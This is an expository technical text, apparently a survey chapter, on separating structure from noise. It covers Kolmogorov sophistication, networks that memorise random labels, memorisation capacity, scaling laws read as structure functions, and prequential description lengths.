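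The two problems in the paper's title are harder to avoid. The first is underfitting, where structure is treated as noise. Requiring programs to always halt excludes the universal program, but not one with a time limit. Bloem and colleagues set the limit with the Ackermann function, which a short program can compute and which grows so fast that no realistic computation would reach the limit. The resulting program always halts, has a fixed length, and prints any ordinary string when given that string's shortest program. Once the slack covers that fixed length, the time-limited program is an admissible model for almost everything. For some universal machines, it always determines the sophistication of ordinary strings. Films then get the same low value as static, and their landscapes, dialogue and plots all count as noise.

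The link with logical depth leads to the same conclusion, since the time-limited program is the timer model from that proof with a very short timer. Using sets instead of programs makes no real difference. The set of all strings that some m-bit program prints within the time limit takes only about log m bits to describe, plus a constant. It has at most 2^m members, so with m = K(x) it is a sufficient model up to a logarithmic term. It is also a strong model, because its description is short. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* presents the agreement between sets, distributions and programs as evidence that sophistication is robust. The three classes do agree, but each contains a version of the time-limited universal model, so their agreement does not answer this objection. The objection depends on the class being that broad, and a narrower class can exclude such models.

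The second problem is overfitting, where noise ends up in the model. The set that contains only x doesn't normally determine the sophistication, because a simpler model is supposed to do equally well. Bloem and colleagues show that on some universal machines, every model except these single-string sets carries a fixed penalty, which can be arbitrarily large. With a penalty of 50 bits, the total for the 10-bit model of the earlier 1,000-bit string rises from 474 to 524 bits, while the set containing only x still takes 474. If the slack is 20 bits, the 10-bit model no longer qualifies, and the sophistication rises from 10 to 474.

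This objection applies when the slack is constant. If the slack grows with log n, it eventually exceeds any fixed penalty, and the choice of machine stops mattering for long strings with a steep drop to the line. Strings whose curves run just above the line remain sensitive, for the reason given earlier. Narrowing the class of models helps less here than with underfitting, because even without single-string sets, a machine could give short codes to sets of two strings in the same way. Sophistication depends on how many bits the code assigns to each model, and the same issue arises in choosing a code for a network's weights.

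Bloem and colleagues describe their case against any objective separation of structure from noise as informal, and say they would be happy to be proved wrong. Still, the underfitting argument seems decisive against sophistication with unrestricted models, at least as a measure of what people ordinarily call structure in a text or an image. Sophistication can still be used as a measure of extreme depth, or defined relative to a chosen class of models.

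### Narrower classes of models

Two papers from late 2026 take the second option. Banerjee uses symmetry to choose the class. A group of transformations divides all strings into sets, and two strings are in the same set if some transformation in the group turns one into the other. For example, if the group rearranges bit positions, each set contains all the strings with the same number of ones, which is the model that suits a biased coin.

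The result depends on which transformations are allowed. If any rearrangement of the set of all strings is allowed, every set qualifies as a model and the restriction has no effect. Banerjee therefore focuses on linear transformations, in which each output bit is the XOR (the sum modulo 2) of some of the input bits. For 100-bit strings, this reduces the number of models from about 2^n, with n around 10^30, to fewer than 2^m, with m slightly over 10^8. For every possible shape of the structure function, there is a string for which the restriction has little effect. For other strings, as mentioned in the previous section, the restricted class leaves out a simple model entirely.

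The proof that such strings exist is a counting argument:

1. Form a set S by including each n-bit string independently with a small probability. A typical model in the restricted class then contains about its proportional share of S.
2. Because there are so few models in the class, there is some choice of S for which none of them contains much more than its share.
3. A program can check this property, so "the first such set in dictionary order" describes S in about log n bits.

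S is therefore a very simple model of its typical members, while the simple models in the restricted class capture nothing specific to S. The argument applies to any class that a program can check and whose size is at most 2 to the power of some polynomial in n. Banerjee concludes that any class small enough to search misses some simple structure. A string may still have many regularities of another kind even if a search through the class finds none.

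These strings also show that the restriction excludes the time-limited universal model. An exhaustive search finds S well within the Ackermann limit, so this model would be simple and sufficient for typical members of S if the class contained it. Banerjee's restriction avoids one kind of underfitting but introduces a risk of overfitting.

Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, ask how much structure appears only when the parts of an object are considered together. They split x into two parts, a and b, and take the simplest model that gives the shortest two-part code for each part and for the whole. Writing these models as m_a, m_b and m_x, they define the new structure as

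K(m_x | m_a, m_b),

the number of bits needed to describe the model of the whole given the models of the parts. Their main illustration is a computer program and its library of reusable functions. If a block of code occurs once in each half, neither half alone justifies turning it into a function, but the whole does, so the joint library contains something new. If the halves are unrelated, or the second half only reuses the library of the first, the measure is close to zero.

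The definition is explicitly relative to a class of models. If it allowed all computable models, the time-limited universal model could serve for a, b and x, and the measure would be about zero for every ordinary object. Elmoznino and colleagues also avoid the overfitting problem, without solving it, by assuming that the best model is unique and that differences between models are too large for small coding overheads to affect the choice.

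The experiments use grammars as models for strings and small neural networks as models for images. A grammar is a list of rules that name repeated patterns, and later rules can use earlier names. One experiment evolved strings of 128 symbols over 2,000 generations, once to maximize new structure at every scale and once to maximize the total size of the grammar. The first objective produced grammars with fewer and shorter rules but more levels of nesting. The second produced strings that looked closer to random, with a few long repeats. Total structure and compositional structure are therefore different quantities under this code, although the experiment does not test whether another class of models would rank the same strings the same way.

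The result also depends on how the object is divided. Elmoznino and colleagues repeatedly split strings into halves and images into quarters. They conjecture that the natural division maximizes the total new structure over all the joins, but leave the question open. They describe their practical scores as dependent on the coding strategy, not as bounds on the ideal quantity.

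## Networks trained on random data

Neural networks are also a restricted class of models, and training has no rule that favours the simplest one. A trained network can therefore take far more bits to describe than the structure in its data requires. This excess is easiest to see when the data have no structure.

### Image classifiers with random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR10, a standard set of 50,000 training images in ten classes. They first replaced every label with a random one, so one cat might be labelled a truck and another a ship. A small version of the Inception network, with 1,649,402 parameters, still reached 100% accuracy on the training labels. It classified 9.78% of the test images correctly, no better than guessing. The same network trained on the true labels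 also reached 100% in training, but it classified 85.75% of the test images correctly.

Zhang and colleagues trained networks on random labels with the same settings they had used for the true labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer. The networks also reached zero training error when random pixels replaced the images. On ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network learned 95.20% of the random labels.

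The weights must encode all these labels. A random choice among ten classes takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, so the 50,000 CIFAR10 labels take about 166,000 bits. Having the images doesn't shorten this, because the labels are unrelated to them. Since the network produces every label when given the images, its description can't be much shorter than 166,000 bits. The same calculation for ImageNet gives about 11.8 million bits, after subtracting the bits needed to correct the network's errors.

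Achille, Paolini and colleagues (2019), in *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance*, work out how much of this is structure. They define a structure function for a set D of labelled examples:

S_D(t) = min { L_D(p) : K(p) ≤ t }.

Here p is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible labels of an input, and L_D(p) is its total loss on the labels in D. The rule takes only one input at a time, since otherwise it could use information stored in the other inputs. For example, Achille and colleagues construct a dataset in which one input contains a program that computes the labels of all the others. A rule with access to every input in that dataset could be very short, however complicated the labels were.

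For N random labels from a set Y of classes, the curve is approximately

S_D(t) ≈ N log|Y| − t.

For CIFAR10 with random labels, the structure function starts at 166,000 bits, the loss of a rule that gives each class a probability of one tenth. Each bit then added to the rule removes one bit of loss, because the only way to improve is to memorise labels at 3.32 bits each. The curve is therefore on the sufficiency line from the start. The uniform rule and a network that has memorised every label are both sufficient statistics, but only the uniform rule is minimal, and its complexity is a small constant. Achille and colleagues call random labels "a complex memorization task, but a trivial learning task".

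They also measured approximate versions of these curves. They let each weight vary randomly around its trained value and added a penalty for precision. The less a weight could vary without raising the loss, the more it added to the penalty. They trained the networks to minimize the loss plus β times this penalty. On four real image datasets, the loss fell quickly as the information in the weights grew, while on random labels it fell slowly and almost in a straight line.

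With a multiplier of β, storing a bit in the weights is worthwhile only if it lowers the loss by more than β bits. As β rose, networks stopped fitting random labels at about the same threshold whether there were 20,000, 30,000 or 40,000 of them, and they continued to fit the real datasets at higher values of β. The slope of the curve, unlike the total number of bits, therefore distinguishes structure from noise. In the ideal theory, the threshold for random labels is exactly β = 1. The measured threshold differed because the code for the weights was not ideal.

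The architecture doesn't help to make this distinction. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes from the random-label results that deep learning does not use a simple class of models, yet it generalises well on real data. The two Inception networks on CIFAR10 have the same architecture, number of parameters and training accuracy, so any difference in what they have learned must be in the values of their weights.

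### How many bits a network can memorise

Random data also let researchers measure how much a network can store. John Morris and colleagues did this for language models in a paper first released in 2025 and now titled *How much can language models memorize?* They divide a network's information about its training data into unintended memorisation, which concerns the specific dataset, and generalisation, which concerns the process that produced the data.

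The division starts from Kolmogorov complexity. A network θ contains K(x) − K(x|θ) bits of information about a text x. Some of these bits would also be available from a description s of the source of the data. The unintended memorisation is the help that the network still gives to someone who already has s:

K(x|s) − K(x|s, θ).

The remainder is generalisation. These quantities cannot be computed, so code lengths from predicted probabilities are used instead. For ordinary text the source is unknown, so another predictor must replace it, and the result depends on which predictor is chosen.

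With uniformly random data this difficulty disappears, because knowing the source gives no help with any particular string. Everything that the network knows about the data is then memorised. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, write the total for n random labels with V possible values as the sum of

log V + log p(y)

over the labels, where p(y) is the probability that the network gives to the correct label y. If there are 115 possible values, a uniform guess costs 6.85 bits. A network that gives the correct value a probability of one half needs only 1 bit, so it has stored 5.85 bits about that label.

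Morris and colleagues trained networks on growing amounts of random data and found that GPT-style networks can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a network with a million parameters can hold 3.6 million random bits, or 450 kilobytes. Training software usually stores each parameter as a 16-bit or 32-bit number, so most of the bits in each parameter go unused.

When random data exceed a network's capacity, the network can memorise only some of them, but with ordinary text it can also generalise. Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of language models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the models memorise until their capacity is full, after which unintended memorisation declines and they begin to generalise. The abstract of an earlier version of their paper called this "grokking", a word that usually means generalisation long after a network has fitted its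 training data.

A network can generalise without filling its capacity, though. Song and Ye trained small networks on division modulo a prime number, and some generalised immediately even though their estimated capacity was well above the number of bits needed to memorise the training answers. Song and Ye's explanation is that a small network may find the rule for division before it has time to memorise the answers. In their experiments, the time needed to memorise random labels depended almost entirely on the share of the capacity that the labels would fill. Their fitted formula gives about 37 passes through the data when the share is a tenth, and about 3,100 when it is a half.

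Other measurements gave lower capacities. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained networks on 100,000 random 100-bit sequences, with some sequences appearing far more often than others. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) used facts in the form (Paris, capital of, France), but chose the last item at random.

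| Study | Random data | What counts as stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Bitstrings | Bits saved compared with a uniform guess | 3.6 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Facts about named entities | Datasets memorised without any error | 2.04–2.19 |
| Song and Ye | Labels for short inputs | Bits saved compared with a uniform guess | 0.785 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Sequences of 100 bits | Sequences with at least 90% of bits predicted correctly | 0.5–1 |

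The method of counting explains some of the spread. Nguyen and colleagues credit the network with all 100 bits of a sequence once it predicts 90 of them correctly, although specifying where the ten errors are would take about 44 more bits. Training also matters. Basareh and colleagues cite work by Allen-Zhu and Li in which networks stored about 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures to each fact and about 2 bits after 1,000. These figures are best read as what a particular training procedure achieved, which may be less than the architecture allows.

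Basareh and colleagues go further and argue that poor training also explains why earlier studies found capacity to be proportional to the number of parameters. They searched for the narrowest one-layer network that could memorise every fact in a dataset, tuning the training settings extensively and making up to 40,000 passes through the data. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. The largest dataset had 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, which take about 700,000 bits, and the network's attention and feed-forward layers had just 4,617 parameters. That would be about 150 bits per parameter, far more than a 32-bit number can hold.

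The missing storage is in the embedding table, which contains a list of numbers for each entity and relation. The table accounts for 99% of that network's parameters and grows with the number of entities. When Basareh and colleagues count every parameter, they get the figure of just over 2 bits in the table above, and this figure levels off for the larger datasets. Their objection changes the relation between capacity and width, but their numbers are still consistent with capacity being roughly proportional to the total number of parameters.

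### What remains after training on noise

A network trained on images with random labels can still learn the structure of the images, even though the labels have no relation to them. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports experiments in which networks were trained first on CIFAR10 images with random labels and then on different images with either real or random labels. The first stage sometimes helped the second because the networks had learned properties of the images. It could also hurt because the later layers had become too specialised. Testing a measure on pure noise therefore requires random inputs as well as random labels.

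Training on random data may still leave a network with something useful. After 40,000 training steps, Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the random sequences with new ones. Accuracy dropped to chance at once but recovered much faster than it had first risen, an effect they call meta-memorization. The largest one-layer network, with 57 million parameters, memorised some of the new sequences after seeing them once.

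Nguyen and colleagues traced this to the different roles of the network's layers. The attention layer, which collects information from earlier positions, learns to pass on a representation that identifies the sequence so far. The feed-forward layers store the sequences. By the end of training on the new set, the network had forgotten the original one. When they restored the old feed-forward weights and kept the new attention weights, accuracy on the original sequences rose above chance again. The attention weights therefore work to some extent with either set, although they do not help predict a random sequence that the network has never seen.

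### Total bits, structure and memorised noise

These experiments involve three different quantities:

- The total number of bits in the network is the length of its shortest description, whatever those bits encode.
- The bits that are structure describe regularities that also hold for new data from the same source.
- The bits that are memorised noise apply only to particular training examples.

Structure and memorised noise may not account for all the information in a trained network's weights. The skill that Nguyen and colleagues found is neither, and a practical code for the weights may also use bits to encode remnants of their random starting values.

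A single network can contain large amounts of both memorised noise and information that generalises. Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the CIFAR10 labels. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every noise level, but their test error rose steadily with the noise. Suppose each label has a 50% chance of being replaced by a random one. For someone who knows the true class of every image, the new labels still contain about 2.42 bits each, or 121,000 bits in total. A network that reproduces them must contain at least that much memorised noise. It also contains the information it uses to classify new images better than chance, but neither its training accuracy nor its total description length shows how many bits that information takes.

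The number of bits that a network saves on its training data doesn't show this either. On random data, a network must store one bit for every bit it saves, but on structured data it can save far more than it stores. For example, a very short model saves about 531,000 bits on the earlier record of a million biased coin tosses. The Kolmogorov version of the definition by Morris and colleagues avoids this problem because K(x) already accounts for the bias. The problem returns if one measures the saving against a uniform guess.

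### Five checks for a practical measure

A measure of how much structure a network has learned should pass five checks.

1. Repeating data score low. Accuracy on new data fails this check, since it is perfect for a network that has learned only to continue 010101.

2. Random data score low even when the network has memorised them. The total description length fails here, with at least 166,000 bits for the CIFAR10 network and its random labels. The check is only meaningful if high training accuracy confirms the memorisation, because a network that sees each random example once may store very little. The score does not have to be exactly zero, given what networks can learn from noise about memorising.

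3. Structured data score above both. A measure that is always zero would pass the first two checks. The size of the smallest network that fits the data fails this one. When Basareh and colleagues made the relations in their facts symmetric, so that each fact implied its reverse, narrower networks could memorise datasets of 360 or more facts. Ranking datasets by the required network size would therefore put the random facts above the structured ones.

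4. The score does not merely follow parameter count or data entropy. Entropy is the average number of bits that even a perfect predictor would need for the data. As mentioned in the first section, compressed weights still take up more space the more parameters a network has. Qiu and colleagues point out that codes for the sequence of training data have a different problem, because they continue to grow with the entropy of the data after the network has stopped learning. Requential coding, which records only which of a network's own samples it trains on, is their attempt to avoid both problems.

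5. The score describes the trained network itself, not only its data or training run. Sophistication fails this check even in theory, because it has the same value for every network trained on the same data. Networks can differ in how much of the available structure they find. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, symmetric facts required networks as wide as random ones, and the advantage appeared only with more thorough tuning. A training run can also include things that the final network no longer contains. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, a score that added up the losses over the whole run would still include the original sequences, which the final network had forgotten.

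## Loss against model size as an approximate structure function

Language model developers often train networks of many sizes on similar text and plot each network's loss against its parameter count. The plot resembles a structure function, because both show how low the loss can get within a size limit. If the resemblance is close enough, the size at which the curve stops falling would indicate how much structure the text contains.

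Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, develop this comparison. They use the structure function for probability distributions,

h_x(α) = min { −log P(x) : K(P) ≤ α }.

Here x is the whole training text, and −log P(x) is the total loss of the predictor P on it. Dividing that loss by the number of tokens gives the average loss that developers plot. Pan and colleagues regard h_x as a lower bound on the loss curves of language models of every architecture, because it gives the loss of the best possible predictor at each level of complexity.

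But the two curves end differently. The structure function reaches 0 once the model is large enough to contain all of x, including the noise. Developers usually plot the loss on new text. Memorising noise does not lower that loss, so their curve levels off at the entropy of the text. Pan and colleagues place the minimal sufficient statistic where the loss on new text reaches this floor. Beyond that point, the training loss drops only because the model memorises accidental details, such as the exact wording in which the training text states a fact.

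### Scaling laws

Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 that the loss falls in a regular way as networks, datasets and computing budgets grow, and Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues refined the relation in 2022. A common form of this scaling law is

L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^a + B/D^b.

L is the average loss per token on new text, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. L₀ is the irreducible loss, which remains however large N and D become. The positive constants A, B, a and b come from fitting the formula to measurements. The second term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. Both are power laws, so each doubling of N divides the second term by the same factor, 2^a.

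If D stays fixed while N grows, the loss levels off at L₀ + B/D^b, which is above L₀. The flat part of such a curve therefore overestimates the noise in the text. Many published curves instead show the lowest loss for a given computing budget, so N and D change together. The points on these curves belong to different datasets, whereas a structure function describes a single x.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, use the scaling law to ask when a small network could catch up with a large one. With unlimited data, a network of N parameters approaches a loss of L₀ + A/N^a. If a larger network trained on limited data already has a loss below the small network's limit, no amount of extra data will let the small network catch up. Huang and colleagues say the power law may not hold with unlimited data, so they treat the argument as a motivation for experiments.

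### Text as syntax and facts

Pan and colleagues explain the shape of the curve with a simplified account of text in which each sentence expresses a fact in a suitable syntactic pattern. For example, a sentence can express the fact that Alice's date of birth is January 1, 2000 by saying that she "was born" or "entered the world" on that day. The syntax has a fixed number of parameters, while the number of facts keeps growing.

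The facts come from a random process that statisticians describe as customers choosing tables in a restaurant, where each table stands for a cluster of knowledge. Each new customer either starts a new table or joins an occupied one, with a probability that rises with the number of people already there. New tables keep appearing, but ever more slowly, and popular tables attract most of the customers. In the long run, the frequency of the k-th most common cluster is proportional to k^−s, for some s greater than 1.

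Pan and colleagues first consider an ideal predictor of unlimited size that learns from n sentences. They prove an upper bound on how far its average loss exceeds the entropy. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound has one term for syntax that shrinks like 1/n and another for facts that shrinks like 1/n^(1−1/s). With s = 1.2, using 1,000 times as many sentences divides the syntax term by 1,000 but the fact term by only about 3. The predictor should therefore learn syntax early and facts much more slowly, starting with the most common ones.

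To study the effect of size, they leave out syntax and ask how a predictor that knows the true source should divide C bits of memory among the facts:

1. The excess loss on a fact falls exponentially with the number of bits devoted to it. Its effect on the average loss is this excess multiplied by the frequency of the fact.
2. The best use of each additional bit is wherever it lowers the average loss most. Common facts get memory first, until a further bit on them saves no more than the first bit on a rarer fact.
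3. When the memory runs out, all facts below some frequency have received none. The number of facts with any memory is proportional to C.

The remaining excess loss is proportional to C^−(s−1), a power law in memory size. With s = 1.2, doubling the memory cuts the excess by about 13% and makes room for facts up to 2.3 times rarer.

This also explains why the curve is smooth. The structure function of a text with facts of every frequency has a very large number of small drops. Pan and colleagues contrast it with the curve for a string whose first part alternates between 0 and 1, whose second part has a subtler pattern based on prime numbers, and whose third part is random. That curve drops once for each pattern and then runs along the sufficiency line.

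### The frequency threshold

To test these predictions, Pan and colleagues invented 400,000 people, each with a date of birth, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and an employer's city. They wrote these facts into sentences using 50 templates for each attribute. How often each person appeared followed a power law, so some people appeared far more often than others. They then trained networks with 3.4 million to 253 million parameters on 1.45 billion tokens of this text, usually in four passes.

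As the networks grew, the loss fell first on the most common facts and later on the rarer ones. A network with 7.2 million parameters consistently gave wrong answers about facts that occurred fewer than 508 times, however many passes it made through the data.

This threshold gives a rough idea of the slope of the structure function. Suppose a fact occurs 508 times and each bit of it missing from the model adds one bit of loss at every occurrence. Storing that bit then reduces the total loss by 508 bits. If the network used its memory as well as possible, the structure function at this size would still be falling by about 500 bits for each bit added to the model, far more steeply than the sufficiency line. Many of the facts the network failed to learn are therefore structure that a larger network could capture.

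The pattern changed when everyone appeared equally often. The loss stayed nearly flat until the networks reached a critical size, then dropped sharply and levelled off again. Small networks still named the right employer's city about 7% of the time, because they always answered New York. Pan and colleagues suggest that the loss stayed flat because no person stood out, so the small networks learned nobody's details fully, but their theory does not cover this case. The logarithmic size axis may also explain some of the abruptness. If the number of facts learned is proportional to size, the loss falls linearly with size, which looks flat and then steep on that axis.

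On FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, the loss again followed a power law in both network and data size. Networks trained on these pages also showed a frequency threshold on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many little-known facts, and the threshold fell as the networks grew. Pan and colleagues compared the fitted exponents with those from the invented people and estimated that s is between 1.35 and 1.5 for the knowledge in FineWeb-Edu.

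That estimate assumes that the distribution of facts produces the power law. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the exponent for data size without mentioning facts. It derives the exponent from how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance and how quickly uncertainty about the next token shrinks with longer context. The formula has no adjustable parameters and closely matches the loss curves of networks trained on two collections of text. A power law alone is therefore weak evidence for the account based on facts. The frequency threshold is better evidence because it concerns which facts individual networks have learned.

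Larger, publicly used language models show a similar but more gradual trade-off between size and frequency. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checked whether the references existed. Accuracy followed an S-shaped curve in a weighted sum of the logarithms of model size and the number of publications on the topic. These two quantities explained 60% of the variation in accuracy across all 16 models, and 74–94% within a single family such as Llama. Smith and colleagues attribute the errors to interference between facts that share the same internal dimensions, so their results do not establish that a shortage of memory is the cause.

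### Limiting the information in the weights

Achille and colleagues' 2019 task structure function, introduced in the previous section, needs only one size of network because they limit the information in the weights instead of changing the number of parameters. They choose a distribution P over weights before seeing any data and a distribution Q around the trained weights, and measure the information as the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P). This is the average number of extra bits needed to describe weights drawn from Q with a code designed for P.

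The measure equals the Kolmogorov complexity of the trained weights, up to a constant, if P gives each set of weights a probability that halves with every extra bit in its shortest program and Q allows only the exact trained weights. In practice, Achille and colleagues used bell-shaped distributions, which lead to the penalty for precision mentioned in the previous section.

The four real datasets were handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, and two sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The loss fell fastest for the digits and most slowly for the photographs with 100 classes, which matches the usual order of difficulty. The multiplier β, which sets the penalty for each bit in the weights, gave the same ranking. Networks could still fit the digits when β was high, but β had to be much lower for them to fit the photographs with 100 classes.

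*Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks* (2018) proposes reducing such a curve to a single number that measures the amount of structure in the task. This number is the information in the weights at the critical β, where a network stops encoding features that generalise and begins to memorise. In theory the critical β is 1. With a practical code for the weights, one could instead set β just above the value at which networks stop fitting random labels. Random labels would then score close to zero, and the score for a real dataset would count only the information that lowers the loss by more per bit than memorisation does.

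### Other computable stand-ins

Any convenient measure of complexity can also replace the model's description length. Kolpakov (2026), in *Loss-Complexity Landscape and Model Structure Functions*, calls this measure Comp(S) and defines the curve at each α as the lowest training loss among predictors S with Comp(S) ≤ α. The measure must not fall much when a predictor becomes more expressive, must roughly add up when separate parts are combined, and must not depend on trivial differences in encoding.

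Kolpakov fitted noisy samples of sine waves. When the predictors were sums of waves, the error dropped sharply as soon as they included the right frequency, as expected. Decision trees, which predict by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, gave a less clear result. On the same task, the tree with the lowest error on noise-free test data had a depth of 8 when Kolpakov measured complexity by depth, 6 by compressed file size, and 11 by how evenly the data were spread over the final branches. Kolpakov accepts that the result depends on the measure and recommends choosing one that reflects what the user cares about.

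Kolpakov measured the complexity of a small neural network by multiplying its number of connections by two statistics of its wiring, then adding the number of training passes and the inverse of the learning rate. By this measure, two identical networks can have different complexities if they were trained differently. The complexity needed for a good fit also roughly doubled when the noise increased, whereas a measure of structure should have stayed the same because the underlying sine wave did.

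Kolpakov traces the curve by minimizing Loss(S) + λ Comp(S) for different values of λ, much as Achille and colleagues use β. The paper presents this as equivalent to limiting the complexity directly, but that is true only if the curve is convex, meaning it never gets steeper as α grows. Structure functions are not always convex. For the 1,000-bit antistochastic string described earlier, whose curve falls slowly and then drops to 0 at 500 bits, the method finds only the curve's two endpoints. It works for smooth power laws but would miss a real plateau followed by a late drop.

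### Where the analogy fails

The number of parameters is a poor substitute for description length. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* defines the description length of a network's function as the length of the shortest encoding that produces it, so different weights that compute the same function have the same description length. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives a two-part code whose excess length depends on the learning coefficient (discussed in a later section), not just on the number of parameters.

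The fitted exponent depends on which parameters one counts. In the experiment with invented people, each network has an embedding table that stores a list of numbers for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. In the network with 7.2 million parameters, this table takes up about 6.4 million of them. From the smallest network to the largest, the total number of parameters grows about 74-fold, but the number outside the table grows about 1,000-fold. Pan and colleagues leave out the embeddings when they plot loss against size, while their theory measures capacity in bits.

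With bits on the horizontal axis, h_x is a lower bound on training loss, but it can be a very loose one. At 16 bits per parameter, the same network takes up about 115 million bits, but with a capacity of 2 bits per parameter it would hold only about 14 million. Once the weights take up more bits than the shortest description of the training text, the bound is zero.

Training also does not necessarily find the best network of a given size. Huang and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of 32 regression tasks, each of which the networks could learn on its own. Small networks learned the features that most reduced the total loss and neglected rare tasks. In theory, this is the best use of a small network, which agrees with Pan and colleagues. But in a further experiment, Huang and colleagues repeatedly withheld a rare task for long stretches, such as 1,280 training steps, before showing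 it again. Small networks learned something about the task each time but lost most of it as training on the common tasks resumed, while larger networks retained more and built on it.

Huang and colleagues found the same pattern when they added new tasks to the training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks, and in those models updates for different tasks interfered less with one another. A small network may therefore lack a fact because it has no room for it or because training keeps overwriting it. The structure function reflects only the lack of room. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) likewise notes that too little data, a restricted representation and incomplete optimization can all produce similar learning curves.

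Even if training were perfect, a power law has no visible bend where structure ends. One can still calculate a break-even point. For a text of D tokens, with the loss in bits, the second term of the scaling law contributes D·A/N^a bits in total. Adding one parameter saves about a·A·D/N^(a+1) bits. If a parameter takes c bits to describe, the saving equals the cost when

N^(a+1) = a·A·D/c.

The break-even size is proportional to D^(1/(1+a)). With a = 0.2, ten times more text raises it by a factor of about 7, which fits the assumption of Pan and colleagues that longer texts contain more facts. The uncertainty about c has a fairly small effect, since raising c from 2 to 16 bits per parameter increases the estimated number of bits of structure by only about 40%. A more serious problem is that the formula may not hold at the break-even size, which can be much larger than the networks used to fit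 it. Epiplexity, discussed in a later section, uses scaling laws in a related calculation that also counts computing time.

### Applying the five checks

To apply the checks, we need a single score. Suppose we use the model size beyond which the loss on new data hardly falls. Repeating data score low because even a tiny network can continue 010101. Random data also score low because no network predicts new random strings better than chance, however many old ones it has memorised.

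Structured data score higher than both, so the measure also passes the third check, although the exact score for text depends on what counts as "hardly". A text full of arbitrary facts can score higher than one with a complex grammar and few facts. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) treats random facts and structure as competing for a network's limited memory. Under the definition used here, however, a fact that recurs in new text is structure, even an arbitrary one such as a date of birth.

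The score only half satisfies the fourth check. The irreducible loss L₀ accounts for the entropy of the data, so noisier text need not score higher. But the score is a parameter count, so it changes if the count includes the embedding table or if the architecture uses its parameters less efficiently.

The measure clearly fails the fifth check. Each network contributes only one point to the curve, so the score describes a dataset and a training method. Differences between model families in the study by Smith and colleagues suggest that two networks of the same size can have learned different amounts. The information in the weights does better on this check because it describes a particular network and is measured in bits. However, Achille and colleagues obtained it by training the network further with a penalty on that information, so their value describes the network after the further training.

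## Prequential codes and MDL probing

As a network trains on more examples, its loss falls, and how long it keeps falling depends on how much there is to learn. Prequential codes convert the losses recorded during training into a description length for the data, and part of that length estimates how much the network has learned. MDL probing uses the same codes to measure how easily a small classifier can predict a given property from a network's internal activity. The statistician Philip Dawid coined the term "prequential", short for "predictive sequential", in 1984.

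### Sending labels without sending weights

Suppose that a sender and a receiver both have the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10, but only the sender has the labels. They agree beforehand on a network architecture, a random seed that fixes the starting weights, and a training procedure with all its settings. Then they proceed as follows:

1. The sender runs the untrained network on the first image and encodes the label using the network's predicted probabilities.
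2. The receiver runs an identical network on the same image, gets the same probabilities, and decodes the label.
3. Both train their networks on this first example. Since they use the same procedure and the same random numbers, the networks stay identical.
4. The sender encodes the second label with the updated network, and so on to the end.

If p_i is the network after training on the first i examples, the total length is

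L_preq = −log p_0(y_1|x_1) − log p_1(y_2|x_2) − … − log p_{n−1}(y_n|x_n).

The sender doesn't transmit the network's weights, but the receiver ends up with all the labels and the trained network. Memorisation doesn't shorten the code, because the sender encodes each label before the network trains on it. Random CIFAR-10 labels take at least 3.32 bits each on average, however well the network has memorised the earlier ones.

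Retraining after every label would take too long, so in practice the sender transmits the labels in blocks and both sides retrain between blocks. The sender encodes the first block with a uniform code, which gives every class the same probability.

The learning procedure that the sender and receiver agree on beforehand also contains information. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) points out that the prequential length bounds the Kolmogorov complexity of the data only when the description length of this procedure is added. A training script is short compared with most datasets, but if the two sides start from a pretrained network, the prequential length leaves out all the information in its weights.

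### How far networks compress image labels

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, compared the prequential code with several codes that do transmit the weights. The most refined of these was the variational code, which sends each weight only as precisely as the task requires. It uses the same two distributions as Achille and colleagues' measure of the information in the weights. Both sides know P in advance, and the sender draws the weights to send from Q, which is centred on the trained weights. The code length is

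KL(Q‖P) + the average loss on the labels for weights drawn from Q.

Sending the drawn weights takes more bits than the first term, but the sender needs random bits to make the draw and can take them from a second message. Once the receiver has the weights and labels, they can work out Q and read the second message, so its bits don't count towards the total. Information theorists call this the bits-back argument.

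Blier and Ollivier used CIFAR10 and MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. The table gives the code lengths in thousands of bits. The figures for the two codes that send one fixed set of weights leave out the loss on the labels, so the true totals are higher.

| Code | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform code, no network | 199 | 166 |
| Weights as 32-bit numbers | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
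| Weights after network compression | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Variational | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential | 4.1 | 45.3 |

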